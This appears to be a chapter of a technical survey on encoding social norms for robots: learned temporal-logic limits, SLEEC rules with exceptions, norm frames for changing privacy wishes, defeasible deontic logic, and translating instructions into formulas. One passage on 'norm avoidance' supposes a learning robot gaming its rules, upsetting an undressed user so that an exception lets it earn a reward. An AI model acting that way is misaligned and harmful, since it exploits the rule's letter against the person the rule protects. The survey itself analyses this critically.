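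Missed deadlines also make norms harder to learn. In one experiment, an agent watched three others for 300 steps to infer which of 68 possible norms they followed. It learned most of the five actual norms, but its average confidence in the farmer's duty to pay the cleaner reached only 0.4. To pay, the farmer had to run after the cleaner with apples, which was hard to do in time, so the learner often concluded that the norm did not exist.

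### Learning limits from robot logs

Researchers at Texas A&M University developed *EvoPlan*, the planning system that extracts movement norms from logs. Every journey in the logs counts as acceptable, so the data contain no violations to learn from. The researchers create violations by altering the recorded journeys, for example by making the robot faster or moving it closer to people. They specify only which direction of change is worse, and the system learns the limits from the data.

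A language model then proposes formulas in signal temporal logic and edits the better ones over many rounds. A formula scores well if its robustness is high on the real journeys. It loses points for accepting altered journeys and for being complicated. From recordings of people steering robots along pavements, the search produced 17 clauses joined by "and". Four of them are:

- G(speed ≤ 2.603)
- G(min_clearance ≥ 0.483): keep at least 48 centimetres from everything.
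- G(ped_ttc ≥ 0.422): never be less than 0.42 seconds from colliding with a pedestrian.
- G(crowd_count ≥ 3 ∨ min_clearance ≥ 0.6): keep 60 centimetres away unless at least three people are around.

The last clause is a context-dependent norm that the search found without anyone writing it. The robot may come as close as 48 centimetres in a crowd but must stay at least 60 centimetres away elsewhere.

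None of the 17 clauses has a deadline. The search could use time-bounded operators but rarely did, and each clause in the final formula has to hold at all times. This is probably partly because the researchers' standard alterations for creating violations push a speed or distance out of its usual range, which a plain threshold can detect. To learn a deadline such as "within ten minutes", the search would presumably need journeys in which the robot did the right thing too late.

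The formula is also a rough fit, rejecting about 22 per cent of the demonstrations although all were supposed to be acceptable. On separate simulated data, it flagged 52 per cent of 1,696 contacts with people and 22 per cent of 2,599 stretches without contact. The altered journeys were still worth adding, because the formula found without them accepted 98 per cent of the demonstrations but missed every example of the hardest kind of violation.

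### Repairing plans and monitoring movement

To plan a whole task, a language model first proposes a list of actions. A checking program tests whether each action's preconditions hold and reports the first failure, which the language model uses to repair the plan. Navigation software then turns each action into a series of points on the floor. If the predicted movement has negative robustness, the robot keeps the part of the plan that passed and requests a new ending.

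A monitor keeps checking while the robot drives. If someone comes too close, it marks the area around them as blocked and reroutes the robot to the same destination. For larger problems, it records a fact such as "route blocked" and has the planner start again from there.

The researchers also used learned formulas in simulation to shield existing policies, replacing an action if a formula predicts a violation within the next five steps and a person or vehicle is close. They tested this on a driving policy, using rules learned from car journeys, and on two indoor navigation policies, using the pavement formula.

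| Policy | Collisions, without → with shield | Successes, without → with shield |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | 14 → 4 | 32 → 30 routes |
| Indoor, with memory | 38.1% → 18.5% of episodes | 58.7% → 57.6% |
| Indoor, without memory | 30.1% → 5.2% of episodes | 32.1% → 32.7% |

The indoor figures come from 1,839 episodes per row, in which the simulator supplied everyone's exact position. The shield prevented many collisions, but the success rate hardly changed, so most of the episodes in which it prevented a collision must have failed in some other way. The shield enforces the conditions the robot must maintain but does little to help the robot achieve its goal.

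The full system drove a simulated robot through a factory with 9 to 15 people walking about. It completed every planned route in five missions and collided once. In three missions, the robot came within 40 centimetres of someone, which is closer than the learned minimum distance. Checking a planned path can't prevent this if people walk into it afterwards. With 50 people in the factory, the robot collided about 2.5 times per run.

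On a real wheeled robot in an office, the monitor used a simple one-metre limit instead of the learned formula. It sent the robot a new navigation command a median of 220 milliseconds after someone came too close. At the closest approach, the person was 2.5 centimetres from the robot, a margin of −0.975 metres. Repairing a plan with the language model took a median of 18 seconds. That is acceptable for a ten-minute delivery but too slow for a norm about the next three seconds, which the faster monitor has to enforce alone.

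### Seconds and centimetres

Robustness measures how far a signal is from its threshold, so it is a poor measure of lateness. Suppose "delivered" means that the book is within one metre of the reader. If the robot is still three metres away and approaching when the ten minutes run out, the robustness is 1 − 3 = −2. It stays at −2 whether the robot arrives five seconds later or never.

*Time-Robust Control for STL Specifications* (2021) and *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) use a second number, temporal robustness, to measure how far a signal can shift in time before a satisfied formula becomes violated or a violated one becomes satisfied. If a book is due within 10 minutes, its temporal robustness is 2 minutes if it arrives after 8 minutes and −1 minute if it arrives after 11.

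A robot with both kinds of norm has one margin in metres and another in minutes. *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic* (Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that even ordinary robustness mixes units if a formula contains different signals. The pavement formula combines metres, seconds and speeds, and the shield chooses the action whose worst margin is highest. Suppose one action falls 0.05 seconds short of the limit on time to collision, and another falls 0.10 metres short on clearance. The shield chooses the first, because −0.05 is greater than −0.10. If the programmers had measured time in milliseconds, the first margin would be −50 and the shield would choose the second action.

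The usual remedy is to divide each margin by the range of its signal. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) gives the example of a robot that must be past position 5 on a scale of 10 and have more than 30 per cent battery. At position 6, the robustness is 1 whether the battery is at 31 or 100 per cent. Dividing by the ranges gives the position a margin of 0.1 and a battery at 31 per cent a margin of 0.01, so the battery determines the robustness.

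Dividing each violation by a range removes the units, but the choice of range then determines how much each violation counts. If a designer divides lateness by the ten-minute limit and closeness by the 1.2-metre limit, one second becomes 0.0017 and one centimetre becomes 0.0083. Standing a centimetre too close then counts as much as being five seconds late. Extending the deadline to 20 minutes would make it count as much as being ten seconds late, even though nobody's view of personal space has changed. The designer still needs to judge separately how much each violation matters to people, as with the cleaning robot's weights.

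## Norms with exceptions and changes of mind

When people give a robot rules, they tell it what to do and then add exceptions with "unless". They rarely attach weights or penalties. SLEEC (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) rules keep this form. Beverley Townsend and her colleagues proposed a method for writing them in 2022. Lawyers, philosophers and care workers draft the rules in ordinary language, and engineers translate them for the robot.

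### A rule with two exceptions

The standard example is the care robot's curtains rule, to which Assadi and Inverardi applied fuzzy logic. In full, it reads:

- When the user asks the robot to open the curtains, it should open them,
- **unless** the user is undressed, in which case it keeps them closed and explains why,
- **unless** the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, translate rules of the form "p unless q, in which case r" into ordinary propositional logic. They follow the philosopher W. V. O. Quine in translating "p unless q" as ¬q → p, which leaves open what happens if q is true. For example, "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not strictly imply that she misses it if she is in Rome, although it seems to, because a speaker can add "and if she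 is in Rome, she may join remotely" without contradiction. The words "in which case r" add q → r, which specifies what happens if q is true.

Let a mean that the user asks, d that the user is dressed and h that the user is highly distressed. The robot senses these facts. Let o be the obligation to open the curtains, n the obligation to keep them closed and s the obligation to explain. The rule then becomes three formulas:

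1. (a ∧ d) → o
2. (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h) → (n ∧ s)
3. (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h) → o

If the user asks while undressed and calm, only formula 2 applies, so the robot has to keep the curtains closed and explain. If the user is undressed and highly distressed, only formula 3 applies, and the robot has to open the curtains.

The solver treats o and n as unrelated symbols, so if another rule required closed curtains at the same moment, it would derive both duties without finding a contradiction. A designer has to add ¬(o ∧ n) for the solver to detect the conflict.

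Troquard and colleagues also wrote the rule in Prolog and a similar language, so here too any fact the program cannot prove counts as false. If the camera fails to detect clothes, the robot keeps the curtains closed, which protects the user's privacy. But the robot also keeps them closed if it fails to detect distress in an undressed user, so the assumption is safe when clothes go undetected but risky when distress does.

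Assadi and Inverardi object to Quine's reading of "unless" as "or" because it causes errors when a rule has several exceptions. They use "if, then, else" instead. Their objection applies mainly to "unless" by itself, since adding "in which case" already turns the rule into an "if, then, else".

### When the order of exceptions matters

In this translation, each exception counts only if all the earlier ones hold. De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, use the same reading for a robot that helps diabetes patients in a rehabilitation centre. One of its nine rules applies during training. If the patient is not exercising, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise,

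- unless the patient did too few repetitions, in which case it encourages them,
- unless it has already encouraged them, in which case it asks on its screen what they would like to do,
- unless the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

If a patient completes every repetition but injures a shoulder, the exception for too few repetitions does not hold. The later exceptions therefore don't count, and the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. De Sanctis and colleagues ordered the exceptions this way to avoid interrupting a session when a patient merely lacks motivation. They leave severe physical problems to the robot's ordinary program.

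Troquard and colleagues mention a different bracketing in a footnote, in which the last exception whose condition holds takes priority, whether or not the earlier ones hold. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, appear to define exceptions this way, and the injured patient would then get a nurse. The two readings always give the same answer for the curtains rule, but a nurse and a programmer could agree on the wording of the exercise rule and still expect different behaviour.

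De Sanctis and colleagues tested their nine rules on 750 randomly generated situations, and the software selected the expected obligations every time. They had worked out the expected answers from the same reading of "unless", so the test shows that the software follows the rules as written. The test used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, but the researchers simulated everything it would have sensed. Checking the rules added 76 milliseconds on average. Four academics who research SLEEC rules reviewed the rules, but no patients or nurses did.

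### Exceptions that cover too much

An exception can also block an action that the norm should require. Calinescu and colleagues describe a home-care robot that must call emergency support within four minutes if it finds someone on the floor, but must not call during that time if the person does not assent. An unconscious person cannot assent, so the exception prevents the robot from calling for help when the person needs it most. The repair is to limit the exception to responsive people. The robot then needs a new ability to test whether someone is responsive, such as by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

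The tool described in *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) found this fault by searching for any course of events in which the robot calls help for an unresponsive person. It also checks for conflicts, redundant rules and rule sets that permit something undesirable. People have to list what must stay possible and what must never happen, so the tool can only find harmful exceptions of a kind that someone has thought of.

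Another check found a conflict with the rule to call support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose someone falls and refuses help, and the alarm sounds a minute later. The robot must call by minute three but must not call before minute four. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute. This resolves the conflict, but even when there is no smoke, the rule no longer forbids the robot to call against the person's will after one minute. Making the smoke alarm an exception to the ban would have kept the longer ban in all other cases.

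Exceptions can also give a learning robot the wrong incentive. Alcaraz uses the term "norm avoidance" for cases where an agent learns to game its norms, for instance by creating a situation in which a norm no longer applies. If a robot earned a reward for opening the curtains, it could gain by upsetting an undressed user so that an exception applied.

### Norm frames for changing wishes

SLEEC rules list their exceptions in advance, but people add exceptions as their lives change. In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) imagine an agent that holds the medical records of a woman named Karli. She first tells it not to share them. After she marries, she lets it tell her husband about her prescriptions, and after she has children, she wants them to know about her health conditions.

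The agent stores each statement as a norm frame with three main parts. For the statement about her husband, they are:

- **Context:** h is Karli's husband.
- **Behaviour:** the agent reveals Karli's prescriptions to h.
- **Evaluation:** optional.

The evaluation can also be "obligatory" or "impermissible". The agent treats both obligatory and optional acts as permitted because of how it plans.

To resolve conflicts between norms, the agent has to know whether one behaviour is a kind of another. It imagines an act that fits the narrower description, gives made-up names to the people and things involved, and tries to prove from its background knowledge that the broader description fits too. In an example from Taylor Olson's dissertation, *A Formal Theory of Norms* (2025), the narrower act is telling someone that Karli has dementia. The agent knows that a dementia record is a kind of medical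 record, so it can prove that this act shares her medical records. It cannot prove the reverse, because a medical record may concern something other than dementia. Without this background knowledge, the agent would not notice the connection.

An act is permissible if Karli has stated a permission that covers it, the permission's context holds, and no prohibition defeats the permission. A prohibition whose context also holds defeats it in either of two cases:

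- Karli stated the prohibition later, and it covers everything the permission covers.
- The prohibition covers the act in question but not everything the permission covers. In this case it does not matter which came first.

If the agent cannot show that an act is permissible, it treats the act as forbidden.

### Karli's statements in order

Olson and colleagues discuss Karli's later statements in separate examples. Putting them in one sequence shows how the rules interact:

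| Karli's latest statement | Prescriptions to her husband | Health conditions to her children | Any records to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 1. Do not share my medical records. | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 2. You may tell my husband what prescriptions I'm taking. | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| 3. You must share my health conditions with my children. | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
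| 4. Do not share my medical records. | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |
| 5. You may share my medical records. | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| 6. Do not tell my husband what prescriptions I am taking. | forbidden | permitted | permitted |

Statements 2 and 3 each add an exception to the ban in statement 1. Statement 4 repeats the ban word for word, but it cancels both exceptions because it is more recent and covers the cases they permit. Statement 5 then replaces the ban with an equally broad permission.

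Statement 6 makes an exception to this permission, and would do so even if Karli had said it before statement 5. A broad permission therefore does not cancel an earlier narrow prohibition, although a broad prohibition does cancel an earlier narrow permission.

Prohibitions also take priority where two norms merely overlap. If Karli permits the agent to share her records but tells it not to upset her husband, it may share them only when doing so does not upset him.

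### Would a listener understand her this way?

A human listener might well take statement 4 as a reminder about outsiders and keep talking to Karli's children. Many people, including many lawyers, would give priority to the more specific norm. Under a legal maxim, a later general law does not repeal an earlier specific one. The rival principle gives priority to the most recent norm.

Olson argues in the dissertation that only recency resolves conflicts between norms, and that specificity merely seems to. For example, "You must cook on Monday" does not conflict with the more specific "Helping to cook in the morning is optional", because the duty to cook does not require any particular kind of cooking. The specific norm therefore only appears to override the general one.

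This argument works for obligations, but it does not apply to Karli's agent, where a permission extends to every narrower act. Olson acknowledges that this assumption goes beyond the original theory. "You may share my medical records" therefore permits the agent to tell her husband about her prescriptions, which conflicts with her ban on telling him. The ban takes priority even if it is older. The agent follows the specificity principle when the narrower norm is a prohibition and the recency principle when it is a permission.

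This asymmetry is cautious, because the agent can still share a withheld record later but can't take back one it has shared. The drawback is that Karli cancels all her exceptions whenever she repeats a general rule, and she may not realize it. When a new prohibition is about to cancel a narrower permission, the agent could ask, as a careful human assistant would, "Not even with your children?" It already runs the test that detects these cases.

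### SocialBot

Olson and colleagues tested the rules in SocialBot, a dialogue agent in Microsoft Teams. Members of a university department tell it which foods, drinks and academic topics they like and who it may share these preferences with. Before it answers a question about someone, its plan checks whether that person permits the answer. If not, SocialBot replies, "Sorry I can't say." If it has no matching preference on file, it replies that it doesn't know. Because the two replies differ, a questioner who gets the first can infer that the person has something on file, and that fact may itself be private.

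The researchers built 1,536 artificial dialogues to cover the different types of norm conflict. In each, one user states two preferences and two privacy norms, and another user then asks what the first one likes. SocialBot gave the correct answer every time. The researchers compared it only with choosing at random among five answers, which would succeed about a fifth of the time. They did not test a version in which the specific norm takes priority, or a language model given the same dialogues.

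The researchers also wrote the correct answers themselves. In one dialogue, a user called Plato likes juice and soda. He says, "Do not share my preferences about drinks with Socrates," and then, "You may share my preferences about juice." When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the researchers' correct answer is "I can't say." The permission covers only juice but applies to everyone, while the ban covers all drinks but applies only to Socrates. Neither falls entirely within the other, so the ban takes priority where they overlap. Many listeners would take Plato's second sentence as an exception to his first and tell Socrates about the juice. The perfect score shows that SocialBot follows the researchers' rules, but nobody asked users whether those rules capture what people mean by such instructions.

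Olson and colleagues list further limits. The test covered only one kind of act, sharing a preference, and the agent considers only one person's norms at a time. Obligations also never prompt the agent to act, since it uses norms only to check plans it has already formed for other reasons. If told "You must share my health conditions with my children", it would answer the children's questions, but it would not contact them with news of a diagnosis.

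### Default prohibition and default permission

Karli's agent treats an act as forbidden until it can prove that she permits it. Olson and colleagues call this assumption "prohibitive closure" and its opposite "permissive closure". They recommend treating sensitive acts, such as sharing personal information, as forbidden by default, and simple ones, such as walking or sitting, as permitted.

The choice between default prohibition and default permission determines what happens when somebody leaves out a norm. Under default prohibition, a missing permission makes the robot less useful, and users will probably notice and complain. A missing prohibition under default permission lets the robot do harm, and people may notice only afterwards. But a robot under default prohibition would need a stated permission for every movement, so most robots need both defaults and a list of the acts that belong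 to each. Somebody has to write that list, and the same act can belong under both defaults, since walking is harmless in a corridor but not in someone's bedroom.

When acts are permitted by default, an act that nobody has forbidden is "weakly" permitted, in von Wright's term. Karli's statement about her husband gives a strong permission because it is explicit. Only a strong permission can serve as an exception to a prohibition or let a robot explain who allowed the act.

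Olson and colleagues expect their results about conflicts to hold under both default permission and default prohibition. As printed in Olson's dissertation, however, the rule for default permission cancels a prohibition if the person later states a narrower permission, without checking that this permission covers the act in question. Letting the agent tell Karli's husband about her prescriptions would therefore also let it send her records to her employer. Adding the missing check would fix this. The SocialBot experiment could not reveal the problem because it used default prohibition throughout.

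### Defeasible deontic logic

Both systems so far build exceptions into a particular format. Defeasible deontic logic provides them as part of the logic itself. It starts from a set of facts and has four further components:

- **Strict rules**, written p → q. If p holds, q always follows. Anyone who shouts is loud.
- **Default rules**, written p ⇒ q. If p holds, q follows unless an opposing rule prevents it.
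- **Defeaters**, written p ⇝ q. They can block the opposite of q but can never establish q.
- **A superiority relation**, written r > s, which ranks rule r above rule s when the two conflict.

A default rule can also carry a deontic operator, as in library ⇒O ¬loud, which creates an obligation to be quiet in a library. To derive this obligation, the program finds a rule whose conditions hold, then checks every rule for the opposite conclusion. Each opposing rule must either have an unmet condition or be weaker than an applicable rule that supports the obligation. If two opposing rules apply and neither is superior, the program derives neither conclusion. In standard deontic logic, such a conflict would imply every possible obligation.

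The logic also has an operator, ⊗, for contrary-to-duty obligations, which take effect when another duty is violated. O(p ⊗ q) requires p, and if p fails, it requires q. This covers many of the contrary-to-duty cases that cause problems in standard deontic logic.

### A robot arm under changing law

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, used defeasible deontic logic to control a simulated robot arm. The arm pushes a cube across a grid of nine cells to the opposite side, and entering the centre cell is normally forbidden. A yellow sign obliges it to push the cube to a checkpoint first. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green, which permits the shortcut. The ban and its exception are two rules with a ranking:

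- R2: cube ⇒O ¬in_cell(4)
- R4: sign(green) ⇒P in_cell(4)
- R4 > R2

If the cube has broken the ban, the sign turns red. Another rule then requires the cube to be in the centre, which contradicts the ban, and no ranking resolves the conflict. The designers added a rule that stops the arm in this case.

Before each push, a neural network predicts where several candidate pushes would leave the cube. A probe like the ones that Lu and colleagues trained for OpenVLA turns each prediction into a position, and the logic determines whether that position is legal. Waldner and colleagues compared three ways of using the verdict, with 400 runs each:

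| Treatment of illegal pushes | Reached the goal | Obeyed the centre-cell ban |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the law | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Add a cost for each violation | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discard the push | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The arm that discarded illegal pushes still entered the centre when it was allowed to, doing so in 53.5 per cent of decisions in which the sign was green and 7.4 per cent of those in which the ban applied. Most of its remaining violations came from errors in locating the cube. It complied with the law in 93 per cent of runs when the simulator supplied the cube's true position, but in only 64.7 per cent when it relied on its own perception. A four-centimetre safety margin around the cube raised compliance to 88.7 per cent. The logic itself took less than 17 milliseconds per decision.

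Perception errors also created duties that should not have existed. A cube in the forbidden centre has to be moved out, and the arm derived this duty 129 times. In 68 of these cases, the cube was not in the centre.

The ban did not specify what counts as being in the cell. The table records a violation whenever any part of the cube crosses the centre. If only the midpoint of a cube at rest counts, compliance in the same runs rises from 65.5 to 97.8 per cent. Ranking the rules can resolve conflicts between norms, but it cannot settle what being in the cell means.

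In another experiment, the law changed during the run. The sign turned white, which revoked any permission to use the centre, and a new rule required the arm to return the cube to its starting cell. The cube was in the centre when this happened in 152 of 400 runs, and in 112 of these it had been there under a green sign. The arm pushed it out by the next step in 114 of the 152. Revoking a permission works here because the arm can undo what it did, but if Karli changes her mind after the agent has told her husband about her prescriptions, a new rule can't restore her privacy.

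### The warning as an exception to quiet

The warning norm can be written in SLEEC form as an exception to the library's quiet norm: when the robot speaks in the library, it speaks quietly, unless a reader is in danger, in which case it warns them aloud. But the exception applies only when the rule is triggered, so a robot that is silent when the shelf starts to fall has no duty to speak. Changing the trigger to the robot being in the library would fix this, but the robot would still have no duty to warn people in the street. A better solution is to keep the exception in the quiet rule and add a separate rule: when a person is in danger, the robot warns them aloud.

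The SLEEC language also suits the book norm because it has a word for fallbacks, "otherwise", which *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024) lists alongside "unless". Under this norm, when a reader requests a book, the robot brings it within ten minutes; otherwise, it apologises.

In defeasible deontic logic, the quiet and warning norms need three rules and a ranking:

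- r1: library ⇒O ¬loud
- r2: danger ⇒O warn
- r3: danger ⇒P loud
- r3 > r1

On an ordinary day, the robot derives its duty to be quiet without first proving that there is no danger, which standard deontic logic would require. When the shelf starts to fall, r3 overrides r1, and r2 creates the duty to warn. A defeater can handle doubtful cases. For example, the rule creaking ⇝ loud would suspend the duty to be quiet when the shelves creak. The robot would then be allowed to call out to ask whether everything is all right, but the rule would not oblige it to shout.

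Norm frames are riskier here. If the librarian first forbids loud speech and later tells the robot to warn people aloud of danger, the warning becomes an exception, as it should. But if she reminds the robot the next morning not to speak loudly, the reminder cancels the exception because it is the later and broader norm. Even without the reminder, the robot would only be permitted to warn the reader, and another part of its software would have to give it the goal of doing so.

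## Turning spoken instructions into formal norms

Librarians and nurses give rules in ordinary sentences, so a person or program has to translate them into formulas. Dzifcak, Scheutz, Baral and Schermerhorn (2009), in *What to Do and How to Do It*, automated this step for English directives to a robot. Their program translated each directive into temporal logic, to state the goal, and into dynamic logic, which describes the effects of actions.

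### Building a formula word by word

The program used a combinatory categorial grammar. Its dictionary gives each word or phrase a grammatical category, which specifies what it can combine with, and a small piece of formula. S stands for a sentence and NP for a noun phrase. A verb with the category S/NP needs a noun phrase on its right to form a sentence. A simplified dictionary for the invented instruction "Go to the office and never enter the kitchen" could look like this, with the temporal part only:

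| Phrase | Category | Piece of formula |
|---|---|---|
| go to | S/NP | λx. F at(x) |
| enter | S/NP | λx. at(x) |
| never | S/S | λp. G ¬p |
| and | (S\S)/S | λq. λp. p ∧ q |
| the office | NP | office |
| the kitchen | NP | kitchen |

The sign λx marks an empty slot, which the neighbouring phrase fills. "And" needs a sentence on its right and then another on its left. Whenever two phrases combine, so do their formulas:

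1. "Go to" and "the office" give F at(office).
2. "Enter" and "the kitchen" give at(kitchen).
3. "Never" turns this into G ¬at(kitchen).
4. "And" joins the two halves: F at(office) ∧ G ¬at(kitchen).

Each part of the resulting formula comes from a word in the instruction. But the same dictionary produces two formulas for "Never enter the kitchen and go to the office", because "never" can apply to the first half or to the whole sentence. The unwanted formula, G ¬(at(kitchen) ∧ F at(office)), allows the robot to enter the kitchen as long as it never goes to the office afterwards.

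The dictionary also limited the system, because people had to enter each word in advance with its category and formula, and an unlisted word could stop the system from parsing the sentence at all. Real speech also contains false starts and missing words, which make sentences ungrammatical even when the dictionary contains every word. Scheutz's *Robust Natural Language Dialogues for Instruction Tasks* describes later work on DIARC to handle ungrammatical and incomplete instructions.

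### Ownership rules for a Baxter robot

People often state a norm while correcting a robot. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, imagine a cleaning robot that reaches for a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The robot learns that the mug belongs to Casey, that it must not pick up this mug, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. Their system for the Baxter robot stores these as an ownership claim, a permission for one object and a general norm, respectively.

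The norms have a simple format. For example, "forbid trash if ownedBy any" forbids throwing away anything that belongs to somebody. The robot may do anything that no rule forbids. It represents ownership as a probability. If it is 75 per cent sure that a wallet belongs to Alexis, the only person it knows, the rule applies to the wallet with a value of 0.75. The robot does not throw the wallet away if this value is above a threshold that the user has set. With a threshold of 0.8, it would throw the wallet away even though it probably belongs to Alexis.

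The robot can also infer ownership from a reprimand, using Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose a robot gives a cup a 0.5 probability of being Casey's, and someone forbids it to throw the cup away. If ownership is the only reason in its rules not to throw a cup away, P(forbidden) is also 0.5, and the robot becomes certain that the cup is Casey's. If another rule protects red objects and the robot is 50 per cent sure that the cup is red, P(forbidden) is 0.75, and the probability that the cup is Casey's rises only to 0.67. Certainty in the first case is unjustified, since the person may have had a reason that is missing from the robot's rules. Tan and colleagues partly allow for this. If more than 10 per cent of the permissions people have given conflict with the rules, the robot looks for new rules instead of revising its beliefs about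 ownership.

The system assumes that speakers leave out details. For example, "Don't touch my stuff!" may mean "Don't touch my stuff while I'm using it." The robot therefore adds conditions to a spoken rule until the rule no longer forbids acts that people have allowed. It does not extend the rule to everybody's belongings, because a speaker who meant that would have said so.

In simulation, the robot had to learn three rules about 20 blocks and three people: do not throw away owned blocks, do not pick up one particular person's blocks, and do not collect red blocks. The learned rules classified this share of actions correctly:

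| | Told about every block | About half | About a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership known | 99.5% | 94.5% | 78.7% |
| Ownership uncertain | 88.9% | 84.2% | 76.1% |

Tan and colleagues compare these figures with a robot that allows everything, which scores 58.3 per cent. A robot that never throws anything away but allows everything else is a tougher comparison. It would be right about 75 per cent of the time, so the rules learned from a quarter of the blocks were hardly better. When the robot learned while clearing away all 20 blocks, it made 6.3 mistakes on average, compared with 15 for a robot that allows everything.

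The physical Baxter appears only in a video demonstration. When a person said "No Baxter, that's mine!" about a red object, the robot did not throw away that object or the other red ones. It then refused a second person's order to throw one of them away, but obeyed once that person claimed to be the sole owner. A false claim would therefore have been enough to override the norm. DIARC's later rules about whom to trust address this kind of problem.

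### Language models as translators

Language models accept almost any wording, which removes the need for a hand-built dictionary. Their output can still be an invalid formula, or a valid one with the wrong meaning. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) presents GraFT, a system that prevents invalid formulas. At each step, GraFT restricts the model to the symbols that the grammar of temporal logic allows next, which leaves at most 20 options instead of the about 32,000 in the model's full vocabulary.

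With 2,000 training examples, GraFT correctly translated over 99 per cent of the test sentences in each of three sets of robot commands. When the researchers left one set out of training and tested on it, accuracy fell to 63.2, 41.1 or 21.2 per cent, depending on the set, although every output was still well formed. The drop cannot be due only to unfamiliar commands, because GraFT scored just 48 to 73 per cent in the same experiment on the sets it had trained on. The three sets contain only 39, 188 and 142 different formulas, so GraFT may have seen nearly all of them in training when it scored over 99 per cent.

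Newer models do better on harder tests. In *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026) count a translation as correct only if it is true of exactly the same sequences of events as the reference formula. They used three test sets: 678 errands such as visiting places and carrying objects, 1,992 sentences whose formulas have shapes absent from the training data, and 599 commands for a mine rover.

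| Translator | Errands | New formula shapes | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Schön and colleagues' translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model, fine-tuned | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |

Schön and colleagues' own translator uses a small classifier instead of generating text. The classifier answers fixed questions about the instruction, such as whether the robot must never go to a certain place, and a program inserts the answers into templates such as G ¬place. For nested formulas, the classifier instead fills the gaps in a formula one level at a time. On a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, translation takes about one second for the simpler commands and seven for the nested ones.

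This translator's formulas are all valid by design, but a fifth of its errand translations and a third of those with new shapes are wrong. Its templates can express 674 of the 678 errand formulas, so nearly all the errors on that set come from choosing the wrong answers. The test sets contain tasks rather than social norms, although one rule, that the rover must hold still whenever a person is nearby, comes close.

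Every translator in this comparison also received a list of the conditions it could use. Matching a speaker's words to such conditions, known as grounding, is a separate difficulty. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark, VLTL-Bench, to measure it. One sentence mentions a "glass for alcoholic beverage", which the system has to match to the robot's condition search(wine_glass). The best translator got 100 per cent of the formulas right when placeholders replaced all such phrases, but only 46 to 60 per cent, depending on the scenario, when it had to work with the original phrases. GPT-4.1-mini and older models did the grounding, so current models would probably score higher.

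Quartey likewise uses 150 instructions in five real environments to measure separately whether a translation has the right objects, things to avoid and order of events. Unlike a single accuracy figure, separate scores help a designer find the faulty part.

None of these temporal formulas distinguishes an obligation from a permission. In *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate an Australian telecommunications code into the defeasible rules described in the previous section. In the final tests, the models labelled obligations, prohibitions and permissions correctly every time, but they often gave a rule too many conditions, too few or the wrong ones. A fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote 45 rules, of which 36 matched one of the experts' 52 rules in both conditions and conclusion.

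However, versions that differ from the experts' can also be correct. Horner and colleagues cite an experiment in which three experienced coders formalized the same parts of Australian copyright law. Even after the coders had agreed on a vocabulary, only 26 to 53 per cent of their rules matched in meaning.

### Where a short instruction goes wrong

"Don't talk to people on the phone unless it's urgent" sounds clear, but a translator can go wrong in at least five places.

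In an instruction such as "Don't talk to people on the phone", "on the phone" can describe either the people or the talking. The more likely reading is that the robot must not interrupt someone who is on a call. The other is that it must not telephone anyone, though it may talk to someone next to it who is on a call. A categorial grammar allows both readings, and choosing between them requires knowledge about the robot, such as whether it can make calls.

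"Unless" can apply to different parts of the formula. With i for "the robot interrupts a caller" and u for "something is urgent", three candidates are:

- **Each moment:** G(¬u → ¬i). The robot may interrupt only while something is urgent.
- **Once:** ¬u → G ¬i. Only the moment at which the robot receives the rule counts. If nothing is urgent then, it must never interrupt a caller, even if a fire breaks out a year later.
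- **Until:** ¬i W u. The operator W, "weak until", also goes by the name "unless" in temporal logic. The robot must not interrupt before the first urgent event, but may do so freely ever after.

The speaker almost certainly means the first, but even that formula only lifts the ban in an emergency and creates no duty to tell the caller about a fire.

The instruction also leaves out exceptions the speaker may intend, such as when a caller is on hold or asks the robot a question. Tan and colleagues' robot could learn the exception for questions after someone had allowed it to answer a question, but only if its vocabulary included a condition such as "this person has asked me something".

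"Don't" can introduce a strict prohibition or a piece of advice. The temporal formula is the same in both cases, so the translator also has to estimate the norm's strength or weight. The perfect deontic labels in the legal study don't help much here, because legal codes mark duties with words such as "must", which people often leave out when giving instructions at work. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) investigates how such words affect language models' judgements about norms.

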